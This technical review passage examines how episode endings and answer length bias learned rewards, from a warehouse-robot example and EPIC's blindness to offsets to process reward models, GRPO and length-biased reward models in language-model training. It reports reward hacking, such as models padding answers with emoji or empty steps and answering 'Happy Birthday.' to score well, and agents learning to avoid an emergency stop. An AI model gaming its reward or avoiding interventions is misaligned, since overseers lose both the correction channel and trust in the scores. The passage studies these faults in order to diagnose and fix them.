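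The bias was unrelated to how well each version did on the suite's other tasks. The Stable Baselines version scored much lower than the other two on four of those tasks, including tracing a parabola and finding the centre of a grid from noisy observations, yet it had the same bias as the imitation version.

Preference learning gave expert performance in some runs and random performance in others. The implementation compares clips of equal length and ignores episode endings, so the network keeps its initial reward, which happens to favour the right choice in some runs.

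An average over seeds can hide this, so evaluators have to look at the individual runs. Suppose half the runs always leave and half always continue. The mean score is then 0.35 on EarlyTerm+ and, with the cutoff at −1, exactly 0 on EarlyTerm−. A random policy also gets 0, although none of these agents behaves randomly.

Passing both tasks shows little, because an algorithm only needs to learn which of two moves to make in state 1, and behavioural cloning can do that by copying one action. Failing one task also does not show that the bias will matter elsewhere. All the rewards are equal, so a learned reward of +0.001 per step keeps the agent going as surely as +10 would. In a larger task, an offset as small as +0.001 might have no noticeable effect, as was apparently the case with the entropy bonus on Hopper.

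The two tasks are also unlikely to reveal some kinds of bias. The early ending bias of AIRL's formula arises when the agent can't yet behave like the expert, but in these tasks even an untrained agent makes the expert's choice half the time. And because the tasks have only one terminal state, they can't test whether an algorithm would confuse a good terminal state, such as a goal, with a bad one, such as lava.

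### A warehouse robot with a ledge

Testing a learned reward in a larger task takes several checks, because each one misses some problems. In an invented example, a warehouse robot should drive to a loading bay 20 steps away. Reaching the bay ends the episode, and so does falling off an unguarded ledge 5 steps away. Otherwise the episode stops after 100 steps. Rewards are not discounted.

Suppose an algorithm has learned a reward of −0.2 for steps that resemble the expert's and −0.5 for all others, which ranks the steps correctly. If the robot's return is −4 for delivering, −2.5 for falling off the ledge and −50 for driving around elsewhere until time runs out, it learns to drive off the ledge.

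A success rate of zero doesn't show whether the reward or the training is at fault. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out this weakness of judging rewards by trained policies. An easy first step is to score a demonstration and one of the robot's own episodes with the learned reward. Here the demonstration gets −4 and the robot's episode gets −2.5. The robot's failed episode scores higher than the demonstration, so the reward is at fault. If it had scored lower, the researcher should have looked at the training first.

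### Paired tasks of opposite sign

The EarlyTerm idea also applies to the warehouse. In a second task, the expert patrols for all 100 steps, and the same algorithm learns from demonstrations of the patrol. The researcher puts a rail along the ledge in both tasks, which leaves the bay as the only exit.

In the delivery task, the robot now succeeds, since −4 is better than −50. In the patrol task, the robot receives −0.2 per step for patrolling, which gives a return of −20. It receives −0.5 per step for driving straight to the bay, but the drive takes only 20 steps, so the return is −10 and the robot quits. Because the robot, building and algorithm are the same in both tasks, success in one and quitting in the other point to an ending bias rather than a general inability to learn.

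The pair needs both the rail and a long enough step limit to reveal the bias. Without the rail, the robot would fall off the ledge in both tasks and look incompetent rather than biased. With a limit of 40 steps instead of 100, the robot would lose only 8 points by patrolling, fewer than by driving to the bay, and the biased algorithm would pass both tests.

A different kind of comparison uses several target behaviours in a task of fixed length. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, removed the ending rule from a pole-balancing task and recorded 1,000 random runs of 200 steps each. They used these recordings with different sets of preferences to train agents to hold the pole up, spin it clockwise or spin it counterclockwise.

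The pole stayed balanced for 111 steps per run on average, compared with 23 in the recordings. Clockwise spinning rose from 71 steps to 128, and counterclockwise spinning from 72 to 190. No single constant reward could have taught all three behaviours, so the preferences must have mattered. However, this test can't reveal termination bias because its runs have a fixed length.

### Constant rewards as baselines

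Another check is to replace the learned reward with +1 on every step, then with −1, and train as before. Any success these agents have does not come from the demonstrations. In the warehouse with the rail, the −1 robot delivers, because 20 steps bring a smaller total penalty than 100. The learned reward's perfect success rate there is therefore no evidence that the algorithm learned from the demonstrations. With the ledge open, the −1 robot falls off it and the +1 robot drives around until time runs out, so neither constant reward can explain regular deliveries.

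A low baseline score doesn't prove that episode endings leak no information, as Dsouza's failed runs with constant rewards showed. The size of the constant can also matter. If the learning algorithm adds an entropy bonus of 0.139 per step, a constant reward of −0.1 becomes a net reward of +0.039 and encourages the robot to continue. With the same bonus, a reward of zero also encourages it to continue.

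In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent trains on fixed recordings, a high baseline score can have other causes. Shin and colleagues took 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection, and replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. The table gives some of their results with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), one of four offline algorithms they tried.

| Recordings | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
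|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| Hopper, moderately good policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, moderately good policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so early termination can't explain the high scores there with constant rewards. Shin and colleagues show that AWR with zero reward amounts to behavioural cloning, which does well when the recordings are good. In the maze, the recordings are of trips to many random places, so copying them doesn't take the agent to the goal.

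Episode endings may still have contributed on Hopper. Training with the average reward scored higher than training with zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, while on HalfCheetah neither was consistently better. The average has the same sign as the typical true reward, and a positive constant favours recordings in which the robot stays up longer. This is only weak evidence, because each score comes from three training runs.

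To choose suitable benchmarks, Shin and colleagues calculate how much an agent loses without the true reward:

loss = (true reward's score − best baseline) / (true reward's score − worst baseline).

The baselines are the average reward, zero reward and the random policy, and a negative result counts as zero. For the maze, the loss is (134.6 − 44.8)/(134.6 − 30.5), or 86%. With the threshold set at 20%, five datasets remained, none from Hopper.

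The measure assumes that the algorithm can make good use of the true reward. On Hopper recordings from an expert, AWR scored 572 with the true reward, half its score on the moderately good recordings. It scored slightly higher, 617, with the average reward. When an algorithm performs this poorly on good data, a tie between the true reward and a constant one doesn't show that the task is easy without human input.

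Li and colleagues propose a score for how well a dataset protects an agent from wrong rewards. The score is the best possible return divided by the gap between that return and the return of the worst agent trained on zero, random or negated rewards. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst agent gets 80, the score is 100/20 = 5. If the worst agent gets 0, the score is 1. Using the worst agent suits their purpose, since they want to know whether any of the wrong rewards would do harm. To detect an information leak, a researcher should instead look at the constant reward that gives the highest return, because one constant that solves the task is enough to make a benchmark score doubtful.

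### Adding an offset and retraining

The most direct test of a learned reward is to add a constant c to the reward at every step before the episode ends, then train new agents. The ranking of individual steps stays the same, so any change in which behaviour earns the highest return must come from episode length. The returns for the open ledge are as follows.

| Offset c | Deliver, 20 steps | Fall, 5 steps | Drive around, 100 steps | Highest return |
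|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −2.5 | −50 | falling |
| 0.3 | 2 | −1 | −20 | delivering |
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.5 | 10 | driving around |

Delivering beats falling when c is above 0.1 and beats driving around when c is below 0.575. This range is useful to know even if the original reward works, because preference learning can produce a different offset in each training run, and a reward just inside the range may fail after the next one.

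The difficulty is that an offset can also change how an agent learns. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports that subtracting a constant from every reward made a simple algorithm learn much faster in a grid world, although the best policy stayed the same. Value estimates usually start near zero, so if all the true values are negative, untried actions look better than they are and the agent tries them. Adding a constant has the opposite effect.

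*Reward Centering* (2024) finds that standard methods also do much worse when a constant is added to every reward in tasks that never end, where the shift can't favour shorter or longer episodes. With γ = 0.99, an offset of 0.6 adds 60 to the value of every state in such a task. The network has to learn this large common value as well as the small differences that determine which action is best. Repeating the offset test with fixed-length episodes helps separate these effects from termination bias.

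In adversarial imitation, retraining on a finished reward may fail even without an offset. In a maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, the policies that two versions of AIRL trained alongside their rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as agents trained on the true reward, which scored −5.2. New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27 and −31. The researcher should therefore retrain with c = 0 first and trust the offset test only if that works.

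*Stable but Wrong* (2026) partly avoids the exploration problem by training agents on the true reward for a million steps on Hopper or Walker2d, and then for up to another million with a fixed shift added. The agents can already walk when the shift begins, so they don't have to discover good behaviour under the altered reward. The score always uses the unshifted reward. On these two robots, a positive shift rewards staying up, which the task calls for anyway, so a negative shift is the more demanding test.

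### Episode lengths and kinds of ending

Comparing the agent's episode lengths with the expert's requires no further training. In the warehouse, 5 steps against the expert's 20 would be an obvious warning. But the average alone isn't enough. An agent that falls off the ledge in 16 episodes and drives around in 3 averages

(16 × 5 + 3 × 100)/19 = 20 steps,

exactly as many as the expert, without making a single delivery. The full spread of lengths would reveal the problem. Short episodes can also result from clumsiness, as when an untrained Hopper falls over, so the length doesn't show whether the agent had an incentive to stop.

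Counting each kind of ending separately is much clearer, giving 16 falls, 3 time limits and no deliveries. In the grid world with four doors, Jena and colleagues found that the agent with the reward log D had shorter episodes than the one with the neutral reward, but also a lower success rate. It would have looked more efficient if judged by episode length alone. Jena and colleagues took this as confirmation of an ending bias, although the difference in success rates was small.

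The result of a test can depend on which episode endings the researcher counts. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies agents that learn from an expert who can press an emergency stop. In one experiment, the stop counted as a terminal state, and the reward derived from the expert's interventions was set to zero. The agent still learned to avoid being stopped, because a stop meant losing everything it could have collected afterwards. Interventions became rarer but the agent's success rate collapsed, so a researcher who counted only interventions would have recorded an improvement.

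The paper's remedy is to treat the stop as truncation. This suits stops that exist only in training, unlike those in the driving example of Tennenholtz and colleagues.

When an episode hits its time limit, an agent that was about to reach the bay gets the same label as one that was avoiding it all along. Running some test episodes with a longer limit would tell them apart.

### Rerunning at fixed length

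For the last check, the researcher extends every warehouse episode and every demonstration to 100 steps, then retrains the reward and the robot. The demonstrations now show the expert spending 80 steps at the bay, so being there earns −0.2 per step, while lying below the ledge earns −0.5. Delivering has a return of −20, compared with −50 for both falling and driving around, and the robot delivers with or without an offset.

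Combining this check with the offset test gives four cases.

| | Offset 0 | Offset 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes can end early | no deliveries | always delivers |
| Fixed length | always delivers | always delivers |

The offset has a large effect when episodes can end early and none when they can't, so its effect must depend on the early endings. Subtracting the second effect from the first also removes any influence the offset has on learning in both versions, provided that influence is about the same size in each.

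*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this design to a different question. It studies hindsight relabeling, a method that relabels stored experience according to what the agent achieved, and finds that it harms performance in tasks with several objectives. On Hopper, the harm had an effect size of 2.86 when episodes could end early and 0.51 when they couldn't, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

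However, early endings were not the underlying cause of the problem, since Swimmer and HalfCheetah, two robots whose episodes never end early, were among the worst affected. With another variant of the method, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether early endings had any effect. Even a well-controlled comparison on one robot may therefore show that early endings make a fault worse without showing what causes it.

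The comparison also requires that nothing else changes. The seals versions of the simulated robots prevent early endings, but they also always include the robot's position in its observations, according to the paper on the imitation library by Gleave and colleagues. Comparing the ordinary Hopper with the seals version may therefore change two things at once. It is safer to start from one version and switch only the ending rule.

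### Why EPIC misses the offset

Training new agents for every check takes a lot of computation, so some researchers compare reward functions directly. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues introduced a widely known measure, the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC). It should give a distance of zero between two rewards that differ only in scale or in potential-based shaping, since neither change affects the best policy.

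EPIC first converts each reward R into a standard form that removes shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of the step. S and S′ are states drawn at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones.

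Now take the offset by itself, a reward of c on every step. Its standard form is

c + γc − c − γc = 0.

Adding c to a reward therefore leaves its standard form unchanged. Even if the first stage had not removed the offset, the second would have, because adding a constant to one set of numbers doesn't change its correlation with another. The three warehouse rewards with offsets of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 have an EPIC distance of zero from one another, yet they lead the robot to fall, deliver or drive around.

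EPIC's mathematics is correct for the tasks Gleave and colleagues assume, which never end and have γ below 1, so that adding a constant to the reward does no harm. The problem arises when someone applies EPIC to a task with terminal states and leaves out what comes after them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still describes changes of scale, shift and shaping as "policy-preserving transformations", which for a shift is true only under such assumptions. *STARC* (2023) criticises EPIC on grounds that apply even when episodes never end. It proves that no measure of EPIC's type is "sound", which roughly means that a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

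Including the absorbing state makes the offset visible because the offset then varies between steps. In the standard form, rewards for steps into or within the absorbing state are γc lower than for all other steps. EPIC can detect this difference only if the sample contains enough of those steps.

An experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows how much the measured distance between two rewards can depend on the sample of steps. They designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward in a maze except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On steps from a random policy, which seldom reached that spot, Mirage had a distance of only 0.017 from the true reward. A learned reward that worked well had a larger distance, 0.036, but agents trained on it scored −5.5, compared with −30 for agents trained on Mirage. Mixing in steps from an expert raised Mirage's distance to 0.40.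 A sample with hardly any episode endings could hide an offset in the same way.

A simpler measure in the same paper, *Episode Return Correlation*, applies the distance formula to the total rewards of episodes, so an offset affects it whenever episode lengths vary. The three warehouse episodes have returns of −4, −2.5 and −50 without an offset, and 8, 0.5 and 10 with an offset of 0.6. The correlation between the two sets of returns is −0.68, which gives a distance of 0.92.

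Harmless shaping can change the Episode Return Correlation when episodes start in different states. In a simple task with random starting positions, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. Starting all sampled episodes in the same state and giving every ending a potential of zero would remove that source of error.

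## Language models trained on learned rewards, 2022 to 2026

A language model that answers a question also determines when the answer ends. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The model writes one *token* at a time, a word or part of a word. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The episode terminates when the model produces a special end token, and it is truncated if the model uses up its token budget first. Text generation is therefore a variable-horizon task in which the model can end the episode at any step.

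In much of the training on maths problems, only the finished answer earns a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting. A correct answer of 100 tokens then has the same return as one of 1,000. Length can still drift, for four separate reasons:

- A grader scores every reasoning step, and the training program adds up the scores.
- The learning rule divides each update by the length of the answer.
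- A penalty applies to every token, or the program gives the wrong value to answers that never reach the end token.
- The reward model has learned to score long answers higher.

A repair for one of these may do nothing for the others.

### Adding up the scores of reasoning steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of an answer, often by estimating the probability that the step is correct. If these scores are summed, an answer with 5 steps scoring 0.8 each gets 4.0, while one with 12 steps scoring 0.7 each gets 8.4. The longer answer gets the higher total even though each of its steps is worse. A probability is never negative, so even a poor step adds to the total, as every step did under GAIL's reward −log(1 − D).

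In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on maths problems with PPO. The reward was 5 points for a correct final answer plus the sum of the step scores. A correct answer with 5 steps scored 0.8 each earns 9.0, but a wrong answer with steps scored 0.7 each earns more once it has 13 steps.

One trained model, asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. It later produced steps of a single word or an emoji. The step "nothing" still scored 0.13. The whole answer's return was 146.42, and since no step can score above 1, it must have had more than 140 steps.

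The table gives accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training lasted five epochs, or passes through the data. Accuracy with the raw scores got much worse in later epochs, so Gao and colleagues report an early result for that method.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| With raw step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 |
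| With normalised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 |
| With normalised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

Clip and Delta are their two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

r = min(score − η, 0).

With η = 0.75, the 5-step answer above gets 0 and the 12-step answer gets 12 × −0.05 = −0.6, so padding no longer earns anything. But no step can now have a positive reward, so Clip is a negative shift like the one Scherer and colleagues used for robots, and it has the same drawback. On a problem the model can't solve, it does best by stopping before it writes a step that scores badly. Only the points for a correct answer counteract this incentive to stop early.

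Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing, because the check of the final answer already covers it. The intermediate scores cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the rewards for a whole answer add up to the first step's score. The two example answers then get 0.8 and 0.7. The rewards from any later step onwards also add up to that step's score, so under Delta, each step is in effect judged by its own score and the final result.

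Gao and colleagues also tried simpler repairs on correct solutions that they had padded with repetition. With a fixed penalty per step, some of the padded answers still scored higher than the originals, because a step that scores 0.98 still adds 0.48 after a penalty of 0.5. Normalising the rewards by length also failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough.

The experiment is much better evidence that summing the step scores does harm than that step scores help once the summing is corrected, because the best remedy gained less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. Even so, the two methods have become standard references. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists them alongside a newer method that trains a separate estimator of the grader's bias and uses it to set a length penalty for each step.

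### Negative scores and the minimum

If the grader can give negative scores, the sum can also make it worthwhile to stop. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, print a nine-step answer from their training runs. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The scores were

0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32.

With summation, each step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The first step gets 2.54, which is the total for the whole answer. The fourth gets −0.17, although nothing was wrong with it, because the steps after it were bad. The update therefore makes the three planning steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely. The answer would have earned 3.61 if it had stopped after the fourth step. Models trained this way learned to talk about the problem without solving it.

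Cheng and colleagues replace the sum of the step scores with their minimum. They argue that training should judge an answer by its worst step, as people usually do when they use a process reward model to pick the best of several finished answers. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get zero. To avoid rewriting the training code, they multiply each score by a weight close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the rest, then add up the results as usual.

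In the earlier example, the two answers now get 0.8 and 0.7. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so padding gains no reward and there is a mild reason to be brief. If each step has a 10% chance of a bad score, a 5-step answer has a 41% chance of containing at least one bad score, and a 12-step answer has a 72% chance.

With the sum, training of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five maths benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the score reached 49.3, close to the 48.3 from rewarding correct answers alone. These scores come from the best saved version of each model, which overstates the performance of any method that later collapses. The minimum also keeps returns within the range of a single score. Cheng and colleagues attribute some of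 the stability to this, so the incentive to stop or continue probably doesn't explain all of it.

The minimum only delayed the problem. Around training step 270, the model began to give empty answers or ones such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." The grader scores each step from left to right, using only the text so far, so its score cannot reflect whether the answer ends there. A polite remark contains no error and therefore scores well, even if nothing follows it. DAC addressed this gap by learning a reward for the absorbing state. Cheng and colleagues addressed it by checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems, which raised the average to 53.3.

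They describe another failure, in which the model wrote its whole answer as a single step. They traced it to the *baseline*, the amount that the algorithm subtracts from rewards to make training less noisy. They had subtracted the other answers' average reward per step from the reward for every step, which is a negative step offset whenever that average is positive. If the average is 0.1, an answer with a total reward of 0.8 gets 0.6 if it has 2 steps and −0.4 if it has 12. They changed the baseline so that it no longer depends on the number of steps.

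The same arithmetic should apply to agents that work over many turns, such as calling a tool and reading the result, with turns in place of reasoning steps. If a learned grader gives 0.3 for every sensible-looking turn, an agent that can still finish later gains 0.3 by taking another turn first, however large the bonus for finishing. If every turn instead gets −0.1 and success is worth 5, an agent that needs 20 more turns does better by giving up unless its chance of success is above 40%. This extrapolates from work by Gao and Cheng and their colleagues on single answers to maths problems. An agent's turns also change what it can observe and do next, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

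### Dividing by the length of the answer

The best-known length bias in current language-model training comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, and occurs without step rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each question. GRPO calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers are correct, these get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, but GRPO then divides it by the number of tokens in the answer. A wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore gets −0.01 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.001, a tenth of the penalty.

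Liu and colleagues explain that dividing each answer's loss by its length makes training favour short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that at least some of the growth may come from the division by length.

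They found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they checked, although it isn't in PPO's published formula. They guess that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length, so dividing by that length only rescales the update. When lengths vary, the division introduces a bias.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant such as the token budget and does not divide by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, answers grew longer while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, answers kept growing with GRPO but mostly stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and its accuracy was no lower.

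The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't isolate it, because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never answers correctly, and many of the long wrong answers come from the hard ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds some support, finding that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained only on right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison of right and wrong answers with the corrected algorithm and found the same trends in accuracy. The division seems to affect answer length much more than answer quality. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer without getting more accurate.

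### Do negative rewards lengthen answers?

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue that Liu and colleagues' explanation is wrong. Dividing by length makes the penalty per token smaller for a longer answer, but the longer answer also has more tokens to add up. The 1,000-token answer gets 1,000 × −0.001 = −1 in total, the same as the 100-token answer.

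Dividing by length biases the update even though the token weights add up to the same total for short and long answers. The unbiased update already sums over tokens and gives each one the full advantage, so dividing by length is equivalent to training on a different reward, the advantage divided by the length. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, that reward is −0.01 at 100 tokens and −0.001 at 1,000, so the longer wrong answer gets the higher reward.

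Fatemi and colleagues offer their own account, in which negative rewards lengthen answers and positive ones shorten them. For PPO, they show that the average loss per token, which training tries to reduce, is roughly

loss ≈ −R / [T(1 − λ)].

Here T is the number of tokens and R is the final reward minus the value the learner expected just before the end. The setting λ, usually 0.95, controls how far back from the end the learner spreads R. With R = −0.5, the loss is about 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.01 for 1,000, so a longer failed response has a lower loss.

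The T in this formula comes from averaging the loss over the answer's tokens, the division that Liu and colleagues found in the PPO code. Without the averaging, T drops out. The two groups therefore disagree less than their dispute suggests, at least for PPO. The pressure also depends on R staying negative. Once the learner expects −0.5 on a problem, a reward of −0.5 no longer falls below its expectation, and the pressure should fade.

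For GRPO, lowering the probability of the end token provably reduces the loss whenever an answer is wrong. The same is true of every other token in a wrong answer, so this result by itself doesn't determine whether answers will get longer or shorter.

Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. They trained a model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer got −0.5, and the answers grew longer as the loss fell. Since all answers had the same return, the reward did not favor long ones, so the lengthening must have come from the learning rule. A step offset of −0.5 on every token would make the model stop at once, but a single −0.5 at the end, combined with this learning rule, made it continue.

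They then used the opposite pressure to correct this, training reasoning models a second time on just eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. For the smaller model, the average answer over four benchmarks shrank from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The rise came entirely from a multiple-choice science test, where accuracy went from 40.6% to 53.1%. Accuracy fell by one to three points on all three maths benchmarks, though that loss may be acceptable in exchange for halving the number of tokens.

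GRPO can also shorten answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings, and under plain GRPO its answers shrank to almost nothing. According to the paper, terse answers were enough to earn the reward. When the paper's method ran without its length penalty, answers grew until training became unstable. GRPO's division by length pushes the lengths of right and wrong answers in opposite directions, so the overall trend depends on the task and on how often the model succeeds.

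### A penalty on every token

Training with a learned reward usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to the version it started from, the *reference model*. Far from the reference, the reward model's scores are unreliable. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives the usual form. The score arrives with the end token, and every token, including the last, also gets

−β log(π(token) / π_ref(token)),

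where π is the current model's probability for the token, π_ref is the reference model's, and β sets the strength. A single term can be positive or negative, but the average is −β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is never positive.

These penalties can be large. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, with β = 0.05. In two runs the divergence reached about 50 and 85 per summary, giving penalties of about 2.5 and 4.25 points. The reward model gave 4.5 points to one example summary in the paper.

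In theory, the penalty for departing from the reference model pulls answer length back towards its starting point, not towards zero as a negative step offset would. The model can bring the penalty to zero at any length by behaving like the reference. If all answers had the same score, the best policy would be the reference model itself, with its existing answer lengths.

An earlier experiment in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) fits this. The researchers tripled the penalty while training a model to answer general questions. Its answers grew from 100 tokens to 120, compared with 230 under the normal penalty. On two other datasets, tripling the penalty made almost no difference to length.

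When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on problems it never solved, every advantage was zero, so only the penalty for diverging from the reference model remained. The model should have stayed where it was, but its answers soon shrank to under 80 tokens. They suggest this happened because short answers incur a smaller penalty. That is true once a model has moved away from the reference, but it does not explain why the model started to move. Noise in the updates, or the way the program estimates the divergence, may have started the drift.

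Ordinary rescaling of rewards can add a real offset. Huang and colleagues tried "whitening" the rewards, which means subtracting the mean over all tokens in a batch, dividing by the standard deviation and adding the mean back. They found that it made summaries shorter, and the arithmetic suggests why. Take a batch of 50-token summaries that each get 4.5 on the last token and zero before it. The mean is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.63. Whitening turns each zero into

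(0 − 0.09)/0.63 + 0.09 = −0.053,

and the final 4.5 into 7.09. A 50-token summary still totals 4.5, but a 25-token summary with the same score now totals 5.8, provided that the empty positions after its end keep a reward of zero. Nobody set out to penalise length here.

### Answers that stop before the end token

A reward model that scores whole answers may not give a meaningful score to an answer that runs out of tokens, because the answer has no end token. Huang and colleagues trained their reward model's output only at the end token. The model still produced a number at every other token, but those numbers were meaningless and almost always negative. In one summary, they ranged from about −7 to 0.24 before the score of 0.65 at the end. A program that read the score from the last token of a cut-off answer would get one of these meaningless numbers, and one that added them all up would punish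 length severely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns of the same problem and advises scoring only at the end token, with a separate penalty for answers that run too long.

The usual solution, which practitioners call the "EOS trick" (for "end of sequence"), gives every cut-off answer a fixed score. Huang and colleagues used −1. This score acts as an absorbing-state reward, so it discourages running on only if finished answers score higher. For one Reddit post, their largest reward model gave −3.42 to a summary from a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning and −1.66 to one written by a person. Either summary would have scored higher if it had been cut off. Their trained models did learn to finish, presumably because most good summaries score well above −1, but the margin depends on where the reward model's zero happens to fall.

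*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gave cut-off answers a reward of −10, which is much more likely than a milder penalty to rank them below finished answers. The penalty is easier to choose when a program checks the answers, because the reward scale is known in advance. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that is too long, so a wrong answer within the limit always scores higher than one that exceeds it.

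As with other time limits, such a penalty is appropriate if users will face the same limit. If the limit exists only to save computing time during training, the penalty teaches the model to be brief, or to guess, on problems that need more thought.

A model can also run on because it never learned to stop, and changing the reward function would not fix this fault at its source. Training programs add padding tokens to shorter texts so that they can process texts of different lengths together, and they exclude those tokens from the training. Many programmers also use the end token for padding. The program then excludes the genuine end tokens too, and the model often keeps writing past the point where its answer should end. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token.

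### Reward models that prefer long answers

By 2023, several groups had noticed that models trained on human preferences wrote longer answers. Singhal and colleagues examined this on general questions (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange (Stack), and conversations (RLCD). Each reward model was trained on comparisons of complete answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, and gave one score per answer.

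Unlike summed step scores, these scores do not accumulate over an answer, so there is no step offset to remove. The reward model has learned to score longer answers higher, as it might learn to do for polite ones. This may be partly justified, since a longer answer can contain more information.

In the table, the share of the gain not due to length is the improvement in reward that remains when one compares only answers of similar length. The win rates show how often a panel of simulated judges preferred the model's answer after reinforcement learning to its answer before.

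| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The last row comes from a control much like the constant rewards in robot tasks. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on how close the answer is to a target length, and it did about as well as the reward model. The judges were language models and may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Training on the length formula gave shorter answers,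 averaging 118 tokens, and a higher win rate of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the divergence penalty ruled out easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, and so led the model to write more descriptive answers.

The preference for longer answers comes partly from the data, but the reward models exaggerate it. Always choosing the longer answer agrees with the recorded preferences only 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models during training and found that they continued to give similar scores to both answers in most pairs. Where the scores differed clearly, the longer answer mostly scored higher, including in pairs where the recorded preference was for the shorter one.

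A fix therefore has to change what the reward model learns. The most direct way is to balance the data so that the longer answer wins as often as it loses. This worked well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and the judges preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the preferred answer in the training data.
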